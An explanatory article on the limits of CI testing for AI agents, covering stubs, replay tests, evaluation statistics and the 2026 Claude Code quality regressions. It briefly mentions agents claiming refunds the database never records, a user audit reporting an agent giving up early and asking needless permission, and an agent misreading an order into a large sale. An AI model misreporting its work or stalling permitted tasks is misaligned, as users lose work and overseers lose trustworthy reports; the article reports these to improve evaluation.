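# Why passing checks on a code change does not show that an AI agent performs well on new tasks

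## What is an agent policy, and what does a check on a code change test?

An AI agent is a system in which a model, today almost always a large language model, takes a series of actions to complete a task. It usually acts through tools, which are programs the model can call to search a database, edit a file or send a payment. A coding agent reads a bug report, opens the relevant files, changes them and runs the tests. A customer-service agent looks up an order and issues a refund. Developers often change these systems, for example by rewording an instruction or switching to a newer model, and they can't watch the agent work for days after each change. So they have adopted continuous integration (CI) from ordinary software development, which means running automated checks on every change before merging it into the shared code.

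In ordinary software, a pass means that the function returned the right value for the listed input and will most likely do so again. A pass means less for an agent, and to see how much less, we need to specify exactly what a change alters and what the checks test.

### What a change to an agent changes

The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training. The harness, which some papers call a "scaffold", is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. It determines what the model reads and what happens to the text it produces. The harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has over 196,000 lines of code, according to *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Evaluating an agent therefore always means evaluating "the harness and the model working together" (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*,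 January 2026).

A policy is "a rule used by an agent to decide what actions to take", according to *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on reinforcement learning. The rule can be deterministic, but for language-model agents it is nearly always probabilistic, so sending the same request twice can lead to different tool calls. Authors disagree about where the rule resides. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a policy as a map from everything the agent has seen so far to a probability distribution over its next action, and then equates that map with the model's internal parameters. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits the policy into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the harness. The second view fits this question better because users only ever interact with the model and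 harness together.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, have the most convenient notation. They write the policy as $\pi_{\theta,h}(\tau \mid x)$, where $x$ is the task, $\theta$ the weights, $h$ the harness and $\tau$ the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of model messages, tool calls and results. Written out step by step, this becomes

$$\pi_{\theta,h}(\tau \mid x)=\prod_t p_\theta\big(m_t \mid c_h(x,\tau_{<t})\big)\; E\big(o_t \mid x,\tau_{<t},\,g_h(m_t)\big).$$

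At step $t$, the harness builds a context $c_h$ from the task and the history. The model produces a message $m_t$ with probability $p_\theta$. The harness turns the message into an action $g_h(m_t)$, the environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and the loop repeats.

Retraining changes $p_\theta$. Editing a sentence of the prompt leaves $p_\theta$ unchanged but changes $c_h$, so the model computes its probabilities from a different input and generally gets different results. Both produce a new $\pi$. A reworded greeting or a light round of training may have no noticeable effect, but prompt and harness edits do not necessarily have smaller effects than retraining. *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark from changing only the harness around a fixed model. When Kim and colleagues rewrote only the harness of a small question-answering agent, the agent matched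 the best accuracy that weight training alone had reached, after far fewer trial runs. In mathematics, the same method achieved almost nothing until they had also trained the weights a little.

Here, a learned policy is one that developers change by training the weights, and a prompted policy is one they change by editing the instructions, examples or harness while the weights stay fixed.

Anthropic's course material for Claude Code, its coding agent, gives an example. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file, and an insurer's file includes an instruction not to log the contents of requests and responses. Someone deletes that line to shorten the file. On its next run, the agent is asked to add debug logging and logs a whole response, including a customer's name and phone number. The insurer's privacy script still passes because no field in the response carries the tag that the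 script detects. Another check, written specifically for this mistake, fails and blocks the merge.

The policy can also change without anyone at the company changing anything. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that a provider's new model version, or an update to the documents a system retrieves, can alter behaviour with no visible change to the code. Zhou recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests after these updates too.

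To call one policy better than another, we have to say on which tasks. A task distribution $P$ is the range of tasks an agent may meet, together with how often each kind occurs. If a grader gives each attempt a score $R$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the quality of the policy is its expected score:

$$J_P(\theta,h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\theta,h}(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,\tau)].$$

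This is the agent's pass@1 on $P$, the average share of single attempts that succeed. Nobody has all the tasks, so nobody can compute it. Developers instead compute the average over a finite set of tasks.

### One change to a refund agent, followed through CI

Suppose a shop runs a refund agent (this example and its figures are invented). The agent can look up an order, verify a customer's identity, pay a refund and send a confirmation. Customers have complained about long conversations, so a developer adds a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to settle each request in as few messages as possible. She opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change, and CI starts.

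*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services order their tests, which is the standard order in software. They first run many tests of single components, which need few resources, then test how the components fit together, and finally run a few tests of the whole system, which need many. Each stage runs only if the previous one has passed.

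The cheap tests replace the model with a stub, or mock, which is a short piece of code that has the same interface and returns an answer the test's author wrote beforehand. A stub is free to run, responds at once and behaves the same way every time. With stubs that return fixed requests, such as "refund order 1001, 40 euros", the shop can check that the harness parses the request correctly, that the real refund function runs, and that the code blocks any payment above 100 euros. *Testing your AI logic*, part of the documentation for Genkit, a framework for building such applications, covers the same kinds of checks (prompt assembly, structured output, tool wiring, business rules) and leaves the quality of real output to a separate evaluation. Genkit also supplies a stub that returns the assembled prompt, so a test can confirm that the prompt contains the new sentence.

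No such test can show how the sentence affects the agent's behaviour, because the stub replaces $p_\theta$ in the formula above with a script. Pydantic's *Testing*, from the documentation of another framework, gives an example in which the user asks about the weather in London on 28 November 2024. The default stub calls the weather tool with the location "a" and the date 1 January 2024, because those values are hardcoded. More elaborate stubs can pick a date out of the request, but they too follow a rule that the test's author wrote. If our developer had told the agent to refund everybody twice, this layer of tests would still have passed unless one of them compared the prompt's wording.

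The next check is an end-to-end test with the live model. A scripted customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle, and the agent works in a copy of the shop's systems. The grader checks the final state of the environment, which Anthropic calls the outcome, and not just the transcript, because an agent can say it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. A pass shows that all the parts work together and that one trajectory, sampled from the policy $\pi_{\theta,h}(\cdot\mid x)$ for a single task $x$, ended correctly.

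The last step is a small suite of live tasks. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and the shop has 25. The suite's graders resemble those in Anthropic's sample for a refund case. One checks that the database shows the refund as processed and the ticket as resolved. Another checks that the agent called the identity tool and kept the payment under the limit, and a second language model grades the tone of the conversation against a written rubric. The new version passes 23 of the 25 tasks, or 92 per cent, the same number as the old version, and the shop accepts the change.

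This is the only step where the new sentence could affect the result on more than one task, and it covers only those 25 tasks. Because the agent attempts each task only once, luck could also affect the results a good deal. None of the 25 involves a gift, where the person asking for the money is not the person who paid, so CI doesn't test whether an agent told to be brief still asks for proof of purchase in that case.

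Many projects seem to do less than this imaginary shop. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the unit tests of 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Over 70 per cent of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, and under 5 per cent went to the part where the model plans. Prompts appeared in around 1 per cent of tests. The study counted unit tests in public repositories, so it would miss live suites that companies run elsewhere. Even the ordinary code is thinly tested. Xiong and colleagues studied the harness code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used agents. On average, the existing tests ran 44 per cent of its lines, with a range from 5 per cent in one agent to 93 per cent in another. When the researchers planted artificial faults in that code, the tests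 detected about a third of them.

### What kind of task set is the suite?

Machine learning developers use separate sets of tasks for three purposes. They fit the system to a training set, choose among versions using a validation set (or development set), and measure the chosen version on a test set that they used for neither fitting nor choosing. They need the test set because the version with the highest validation score tends to have been partly lucky, so its score overstates its performance on average.

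None of this depends on training weights. *ActiveSaddler* (2026), which describes a method for improving harnesses automatically, assumes three sets with no tasks in common and selects the final harness on the development set. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) also selects on validation performance and measures on a separate test set. But this separation is easy to break. Kim and colleagues keep separate data for weights, harness and test, yet their published procedure returns whichever version scored best on the test set. By the strict definition, that makes the test set a validation set. The reported accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high, though the same is true of the methods they compare against.

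The dozen tedious conversations the developer read before writing her sentence were her training tasks. The 25 tasks used to decide the merge are a validation set, even if the shop calls them something else, and there is no test set. Her local validation consists of all the checks she ran on tasks she already had, stubs included. A held-out set would consist of tasks that were not used to build, tune or select the agent.

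Anthropic instead distinguishes evals by purpose. A capability eval measures what an agent can do well, and should start with a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. A regression eval checks whether the agent still handles all the tasks it used to, and should pass nearly 100 per cent of the time. It is the agent's version of an ordinary regression check, which tests whether something that worked before a change still works after it. Once the agent has mastered a capability task, the task can "graduate" into the regression suite. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 25 tasks are regression tasks and the agent passed them all, and that the other five are newer and harder and it passed three.

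Graduation makes good engineering sense, but it fills the regression suite with tasks the agent already passes. A near-perfect score on the suite therefore partly reflects how the team chose the tasks, and can't serve as an estimate of $J_P$. A failure is much more informative than a pass, because it means something that used to work has stopped working.

### From the local score to success in use

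The shop's manager sees "92 per cent" on the screen and wants to conclude that 92 in 100 customers will get what they came for. Two other quantities lie between the figure on the screen and the share of customers served successfully. All four values are invented.

| Score | Tasks and conditions | Who judges success | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$, local score | the 25 tasks at hand | the grader | 92% |
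| $F$, expected score on fresh tasks | new tasks of the same kind, same test conditions | the grader | 84% |
| $C$, expected score in use | the tasks and conditions of real use | the grader | 70% |
| $U$, success for users | the tasks and conditions of real use | the users | 55% |

The CI run filled in the first row only. The whole distance then splits as

$$L-U=(L-F)+(F-C)+(C-U),$$

or $37 = 8 + 14 + 15$ percentage points. This is arithmetic and no theory of agents: $F$ and $C$ cancel, so the identity holds for any four numbers. The split is useful because the three differences have different causes, and a team needs different evidence to estimate each.

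The first difference, $L-F$, is the generalisation gap, or the score on the tasks used for development minus the expected score on new tasks. Luck, the selection of tasks that the agent already passes, and adaptive overfitting all contribute to it. Adaptive overfitting happens when a team keeps reusing the same tasks and lets earlier results on them guide later changes. Contamination, where the model or its developers saw the tasks or answers before the test, can also add to the gap. To estimate $F$, the shop would need refund requests of the same sort that nobody had used.

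The second difference, $F-C$, comes from distribution shift, which is a difference between the tasks or conditions of a test and those of use. Real customers paste in screenshots, ask about three orders at once and change their minds, and the payment service times out on busy evenings. A thousand more tasks of the old kind would give a precise estimate of $F$ but no information about how the agent handles these conditions. Anthropic warns that automated evals can create "false confidence" if they don't match real usage.

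The last difference, $C-U$, concerns the grader. For example, the grader might record a success because the database shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket, even though the customer wanted a replacement kettle and gave up explaining. Only the customer, or someone who asks them, can supply $U$.

Any of the three can be negative. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on a customer-service benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the simulated user a better result than the expected answer would have. Graders can also be wrong on a large scale. The same model first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, another benchmark, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After fixes to the grading and tasks and a move to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95 per cent. Some of that 53-point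 gain came from the new harness, which changed the agent policy itself, but Anthropic does not report how much.

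## Why can an agent get worse when every check passes?

For tests that stub the model, the answer is a matter of logic. They never run the model, so unless they compare the prompt's wording, those that passed before a prompt edit will pass after it, whether the edit improved the agent or ruined it:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{the edit does harm})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{the edit does no harm})}=1.$$

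By Bayes' theorem, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change how probable a belief is. If the shop's developer thought there was a one-in-five chance that her sentence about short conversations would do harm, she should still think so after the stubbed tests pass, no matter how many there are.

Stubs are still useful for testing the harness because they can force a call to a particular tool. Kohl and colleagues point out that getting a live model to make that call can take a lot of trial and error.

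But this only works for code that a test runs. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 places in the harnesses of their ten agents where the program chooses a path based on the model's output. The existing tests tried every outcome at about a quarter of these places, some outcomes at another quarter, and none at the remaining half. Developers had fully tested 38 per cent of the decisions about tool calls, but only 18 per cent of those about recovering from errors and 14 per cent of those about coordinating the agent's work. The researchers suggest that tool calls are easier to test because their fixed format makes valid examples easy to write. To test a decision that depends on the previous forty steps, a developer has to reconstruct those steps.

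The untested code contains real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator for harnesses, and its tests exposed 122 bugs in the ten agents, 88 of them previously unknown. They also tried it on 250 past bugs from the same agents. It detected 43 of these, while the best general-purpose generator detected 2, but it still missed more than 80 per cent.

Developers can add tests in which the model itself chooses the actions, but many don't. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87 per cent of them, but evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in only 50 per cent. The study recorded whether such files existed, not whether anyone ran them or whether they worked, so the share of projects with a useful live evaluation could be lower than 50 per cent.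 It could also be higher if teams keep their evaluations private.

### Replaying a recorded failure

The person who writes a test makes up the stub's messages. An obvious improvement is to record a real run and use its messages instead. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that does this and turns a past failure into a CI test.

Chronicle stores the input and output each time a run crosses a boundary, which is a point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. In a full replay, every boundary returns its stored output, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. In a cut-point replay, the developer picks some crossings to run live with new code, and the rest return their stored outputs. If the new code crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original run did, the replay stops with an error.

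In one of the six recorded failures, a trading agent turned a request for about $1,000 of stock into an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The fix was a cap on the value of an order. The test takes the model's first message from the recording, including the mistake, and passes it to the live order tool. The test fails without the cap because the sale goes through, and passes with the cap because the tool blocks the order. If every boundary is a stub, the order tool never runs, so the test gets back the recorded sale and fails with or without the cap.

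Cut-point tests gave the right verdict on all six failures, but Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, fixes and assertions together. They acknowledge that this result validates the mechanism but doesn't measure how many faults it would find in general. Their mutation study is more informative. They made 192 small artificial changes to the six repaired tools, such as replacing > with ≥, and counted how often a test's verdict changed.

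| Result of the 192 changes | Number |
|---|---|
| Cut-point test changed its verdict | 51 |
| Changed only output that the assertion ignores, such as a status label | 31 |
| No test built from these recordings could detect the change | 110 |
| Test with every boundary stubbed changed its verdict | 0 |

None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through, so the tests did what they were written to do. But each recording tests only one input, and 110 of the 192 changes (57 per cent) did not affect behaviour on that input. These changes either altered code that the input never reached or altered the guard without changing its decision in that case.

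Another of the six is a refund agent that paid out the order number instead of the price. In our shop, that would mean paying 1,001 euros on order 1001. The shop's 100-euro cap blocks this payment, and a cut-point test built from the recording passes. If the agent makes the same mistake on order 85, the cap doesn't block the payment, and the customer gets 85 euros for a 20-euro kettle.

The test also can't be used to judge the developer's new sentence, because the model wrote the recorded message while reading the old prompt. In the notation above, the message is a sample from $p_\theta(\cdot\mid c_h)$, but judging the new sentence requires knowing what the model would write given the new context $c_{h'}$. Cut-point replay can in principle run the model live at a chosen step, and the six tests leave the second model call live. However, the "model" in all six is a deterministic simulation,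 so the study has no results for a real model. Even with a real model, the test would cover only one response after one recorded lead-up.

The reverse arrangement comes closer to testing the policy. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock replay" that keeps the recorded tool results and runs a new model or prompt live. A team can do this for 50 past investigations and count how often the new version reaches the old verdict. But the recording only includes results for the tool calls the old agent made, so if the new version queries a different database, there is no result to return. The method in Anthropic's course material for Claude Code avoids this by turning each production incident into an evaluation in which the agent attempts the task from scratch. This tests the policy, but on a task the team already knows about.

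### Claude Code: less reasoning by default

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes, all in the harness. According to an Anthropic account quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, "the models themselves didn't regress". So the prompted policy got worse while the weights stayed fixed, even though Anthropic had published a guide to evaluating agents three months earlier.

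The first change was to effort, the setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic had set the default to high in February, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface looked frozen. In internal evaluations, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in an in-product message. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.

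Here the evaluations worked. They showed a loss of quality and a gain in speed, and Anthropic accepted the exchange. Suppose that moving from high to medium effort costs $\Delta Q$ in quality and saves $\Delta T$ in waiting time, and that a user would give up $\lambda$ units of quality to save one unit of time. She prefers medium effort only if

$$\lambda\,\Delta T>\Delta Q.$$

An evaluation can estimate $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta T$ but not $\lambda$, which depends on the user. $\Delta Q$ may also differ between users. The average loss could be slight even if the loss on long, difficult tasks was large, but Anthropic published no breakdown that would show whether this happened.

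Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, had long, difficult tasks and did complain. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, and InfoQ (2026) reports her finding that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that cases where the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. Her audit is good evidence that something had changed in her team's work, but weaker evidence about what had changed. She pointed to a February setting that hid the model's reasoning, but Anthropic replied that the setting affected only the display. She also placed the start of the decline in February, whereas the effort change came in March.

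We don't know that most users wanted high effort. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people stayed on medium, perhaps because they were content or because they never looked. Some users complained, but Anthropic's guide to evaluations describes such feedback as "sparse and self-selected".

### A bug that needed an idle session

The caching bug was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see at each turn why it made its previous edits. To save money, the system also caches the processed conversation, but drops it from the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the whole conversation would need processing again, so Anthropic decided to clear the old reasoning once at that point. It shipped this change on 26 March.

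The code cleared the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and the agent lost its reasoning for the current job as well. It kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The constant deletions also prevented caching, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

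This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. To catch the bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour, or fake the clock, and then continue for several turns. The first request after the break would look correct, because the developers intended to clear the old reasoning at that point. The behaviour would differ from the design only on later turns. If no test enters that state, the pass rate is the same with or without the bug, just as a stubbed test gives the same result before and after a prompt edit.

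Good evaluation practice may even prevent tests from covering such states. Anthropic's guide recommends starting every trial from a clean environment so that leftovers from one run can't affect the next. This is sensible, but a suite that only uses clean environments will never include a session that someone has left open for a while.

Staff who used the product every day might have found the bug, but two unrelated experiments made it harder to notice. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

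A case that is rare in a test suite can be common for a user. Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case", but Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, singled out this bug in his note on the post-mortem (Willison (2026)). According to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, he had 11 sessions open when he read the post-mortem and does much of his prompting in stale ones.

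This failure did not depend on the model's randomness, so a test with a stub and a fake clock would have caught it by inspecting the requests that the harness sent on later turns. Such tests are scarce. In the sample that Xiong and colleagues studied, developers had fully tested 43 per cent of the decisions that depend on the contents of a tool call, and 22 per cent of those that depend on state built up during a session.

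Other agents have had similar trouble. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness mishandles the response. The largest group was 108 silent errors, in which the agent seems to run normally but the result is wrong and there is no warning. In one report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness shortened a long conversation into a summary that left out the edits the agent had already made. The agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started, then waited for the user. All 255 bugs come from reports that users or developers actively discussed, so the count excludes errors that nobody noticed.

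### A limit of 25 words

Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot. While preparing Claude Code for the model's release, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text placed before the user's messages. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

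After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not say whether the drop is relative, which would take a score of 60 per cent to 58.2 per cent, or in percentage points, which would take it to 57 per cent. Nor does it say how many tasks the evaluation contained, and a few dozen would be too few to detect such a small drop reliably. One of many evaluations may also show a small drop by chance. Seeing the drop in two models makes chance less likely, but the two scores aren't fully independent if they come from the same tasks.

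Anthropic doesn't explain in detail how the harm occurs, but its remark that verbosity makes Opus 4.7 "smarter on hard problems" suggests a mechanism. What the model writes between tool calls becomes part of the context for its later steps, so limiting that text changes the input to every later decision as well as the length of what the user reads. If this is right, performance would drop mostly on hard tasks with many steps, and a suite with few of those would show shorter answers and no drop in performance. Our shop's developer took the same risk when she told the refund agent to use as few messages as possible.

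A steady pass rate is reassuring only about the kinds of task that the suite contains. In this case, Anthropic had weeks of steady results on the evaluations it was running. The case is also evidence against some common advice. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tracking the overall pass rate over time, which "ensures the model's behavior is trending correctly" while developers adjust prompts and upgrade models.

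### What Anthropic promised to change

InfoQ concludes that internal use and evaluations missed all three problems because staff had different builds, the caching bug occurred only in stale sessions, and the evaluation suite was too narrow. This fits the caching bug and the length limit, but not the effort change, because the evaluations had already shown lower quality there. This difference matters when judging the remedies Anthropic announced.

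| Remedy | Problem it would have helped with | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version | Caching bug | States reached: staff meet the same conditions as customers |
| The automated code reviewer also reads related repositories | Caching bug | States reached: a reader can find a fault in a state that no test enters |
| Broad evaluations for each model on every system prompt change, with line-by-line ablations | Length limit | Tasks covered |
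| Better tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes | Length limit | Tasks covered: reviewers can more easily see which edits need wider testing |
| Instructions meant for one model apply to that model only | Length limit, which also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | None directly, but fewer users suffer |
| A trial period, wider evaluations and gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence | Effort change and length limit | What users value, and tasks covered |

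Anthropic has some evidence that the code reviewer works. It ran the tool again on the changes that had introduced the caching bug, and with the related repositories available, Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not. But the engineers already knew that these changes were faulty, and a reviewer that objects to every change would have flagged them too. Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool raises false alarms on sound changes.

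Using the public version would have been of limited help, because the display experiment hid the caching bug there too. A test that leaves a session idle would address the cause more directly. Anthropic doesn't mention adding one, though it may well have.

The remedies help least with the mistake about effort. A broader suite would presumably have shown the same slight loss of quality for a large gain in speed, perhaps with a smaller margin of error. Only the gradual release would help, because it lets some users try the change and object before the rest get it. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to identify and fix all three problems.

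## How many tasks and runs does it take to detect a change?

The refund agent passed 23 of its 25 tasks before the developer told it to be brief, and 23 of 25 afterwards. A suite score like this is an estimate of how often the agent succeeds on tasks of that kind, and another 25 such tasks would probably have given a different figure. The standard error measures how far estimates like this typically stray from the true rate. For an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tasks, it is

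$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 80 per cent on 50 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/50}=0.057$, or 5.7 percentage points. About 95 per cent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so a score of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 69 to 91 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

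The formula fails for perfect scores because it gives an agent that passes 50 out of 50 tasks a standard error of zero. A better approach is to find how high the failure rate $f$ could be before a perfect score would be unlikely. The agent passes all 50 tasks with probability $(1-f)^{50}$, which drops to 5 per cent when $f$ is 5.8 per cent. So an agent with a perfect score could still fail about one customer in 17 (a one-sided 95 per cent bound). To get the bound below 1 per cent, the shop would need about 300 passes in a row.

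The shop's own result of 23 out of 25 is close enough to 100 per cent that it also needs a different formula. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0 and 100 per cent, runs from 75 to 98 per cent.

### Detecting a fall of three points

CI has to judge whether the new version is worse than the old one, which takes more data than estimating a single score. Suppose the true rate falls from 80 to 77 per cent, roughly the size of the drop that Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code. The shop accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall when it is real. This second probability is the test's power. The number of tasks it needs is

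$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta=0.03$ is the fall, $z_\alpha=1.645$ and $z_\beta=0.842$ come from the normal distribution for the two error rates, and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the versions' scores on one task. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

If each version runs on its own tasks, the two variances add up: $V=0.8\times0.2+0.77\times0.23=0.337$. The shop then needs about 2,300 tasks per version.

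If both versions run on the same tasks, much of the variation cancels out because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Then $V=d-\delta^2$, where $d$ is the share of tasks on which the outcomes differ. If 10 per cent differ, $V=0.0991$ and the shop needs about 680 tasks. It should expect about 44 of them to go from passing to failing after the change, and about 24 to go from failing to passing.

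The 10 per cent disagreement rate is an assumption and may be too low. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to $p(1-p)$. At a success rate of 80 per cent, that is 0.16, which raises the requirement to about 1,100 tasks. Two versions of one agent may disagree less often than two different models do. But if every task were equally hard and chance alone decided the outcomes, the versions would disagree on about a third of the tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

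### Broken and repaired tasks

Suppose the shop doubles its suite to 50 tasks, and both versions pass 40.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 35 | 5 broken |
| Old version fails | 5 repaired | 5 |

The results of ten tasks changed, but the total is 80 per cent both times, so a dashboard that shows only the total would not show these changes.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results, uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ. If the change made no overall difference, each of those tasks would be as likely to break as to be repaired, like a coin toss, so five of each is the average result for ten tasks. If all the differing tasks had gone the same way, six would have been enough for significance at the 5 per cent level, because six coin tosses all land on the same side with probability $2\times(1/2)^6=0.031$.

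A small suite can therefore detect only large changes. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) notes that on 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, six tasks changing in the same direction amount to 12.5 percentage points. Real agents each solve some tasks the other fails, and in the paper's simulations the gap had to reach 20.7 points for an 80 per cent chance of detection. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a change that improved 5 per cent of tasks would reach significance on a 60-task suite only 7.9 per cent of the time. If a test looks only for harm, five broken tasks and no repairs are enough for significance, but on the original 25 tasks that means a fall from 92 to 72 per cent.

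The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. *Terminal Agents* (2026) compares coding harnesses that run the same model. On one benchmark of 80 tasks, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 10 points, with 16 tasks solved only by OpenHands and 8 only by mini-SWE-agent. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 per cent of the time. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, SWE-agent beat OpenHands by only 7 points, but it solved 25 tasks that OpenHands did not, while OpenHands solved 4 that SWE-agent did not. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 10,000 times.

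A test of the net effect can also fail to show whether those five tasks really broke, which is what the developer most needs to know. She can find out by running both versions on them again. Suppose the old version passes one of them ten times out of ten and the new version passes it five times out of ten. If nothing had changed, the probability of a drop that large would be only 1.6 per cent. Both versions need fresh runs because she picked these tasks for their unusual results. If she checks many tasks this way, she should require stronger evidence for each.

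### Rerunning the same 50 tasks

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and the suite may happen to contain unusually easy or hard tasks. Let $x$ be the agent's chance of success on a task, which varies from task to task. If the shop runs each of $n$ tasks $K$ times, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variation between tasks, and $\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]$ is the variation between runs of the same task. Running each task $K$ times divides only the variation between runs by $K$, while adding tasks reduces both.

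Wang found that a simple curve fits how success rates are spread over the tasks of many evaluations. For an agent at 80 per cent, it splits the variance equally, with 0.08 between tasks and 0.08 between runs. The standard errors are then:

| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 50 tasks, five times each | 250 | 4.4 points |
| 50 tasks, any number of times | unlimited | at least 4.0 points |
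| 250 tasks, once each | 250 | 2.5 points |

How much results vary from run to run differs a lot between agents. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 desktop-computer tasks five times. It fully solved 42 of them every time, 2 of them four times and 6 never, so the four repeats added almost no information. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated its test of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was erratic, and 16 of 32 test cases gave different results from run to run.

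Similar results across repeated runs can make a success rate seem more certain than it is for new tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so results varied on only 35. Variation between runs gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point for the success rate on these tasks, but the same figures imply about 3 points for new tasks of the same kind.

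Scores vary from run to run, even on a large benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A team that reports a 2-point gain from one run of each version may have measured only this variation. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, found similar variation in newer models. Its top agent scored 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2 per cent in three rounds.

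A small difference early in a run can change its outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They searched different places, and only one fixed the bug. This happened at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next token. The setting doesn't remove the variation, and it can also change how well the agent performs. One model's score fell from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because the team would then be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one it ships.

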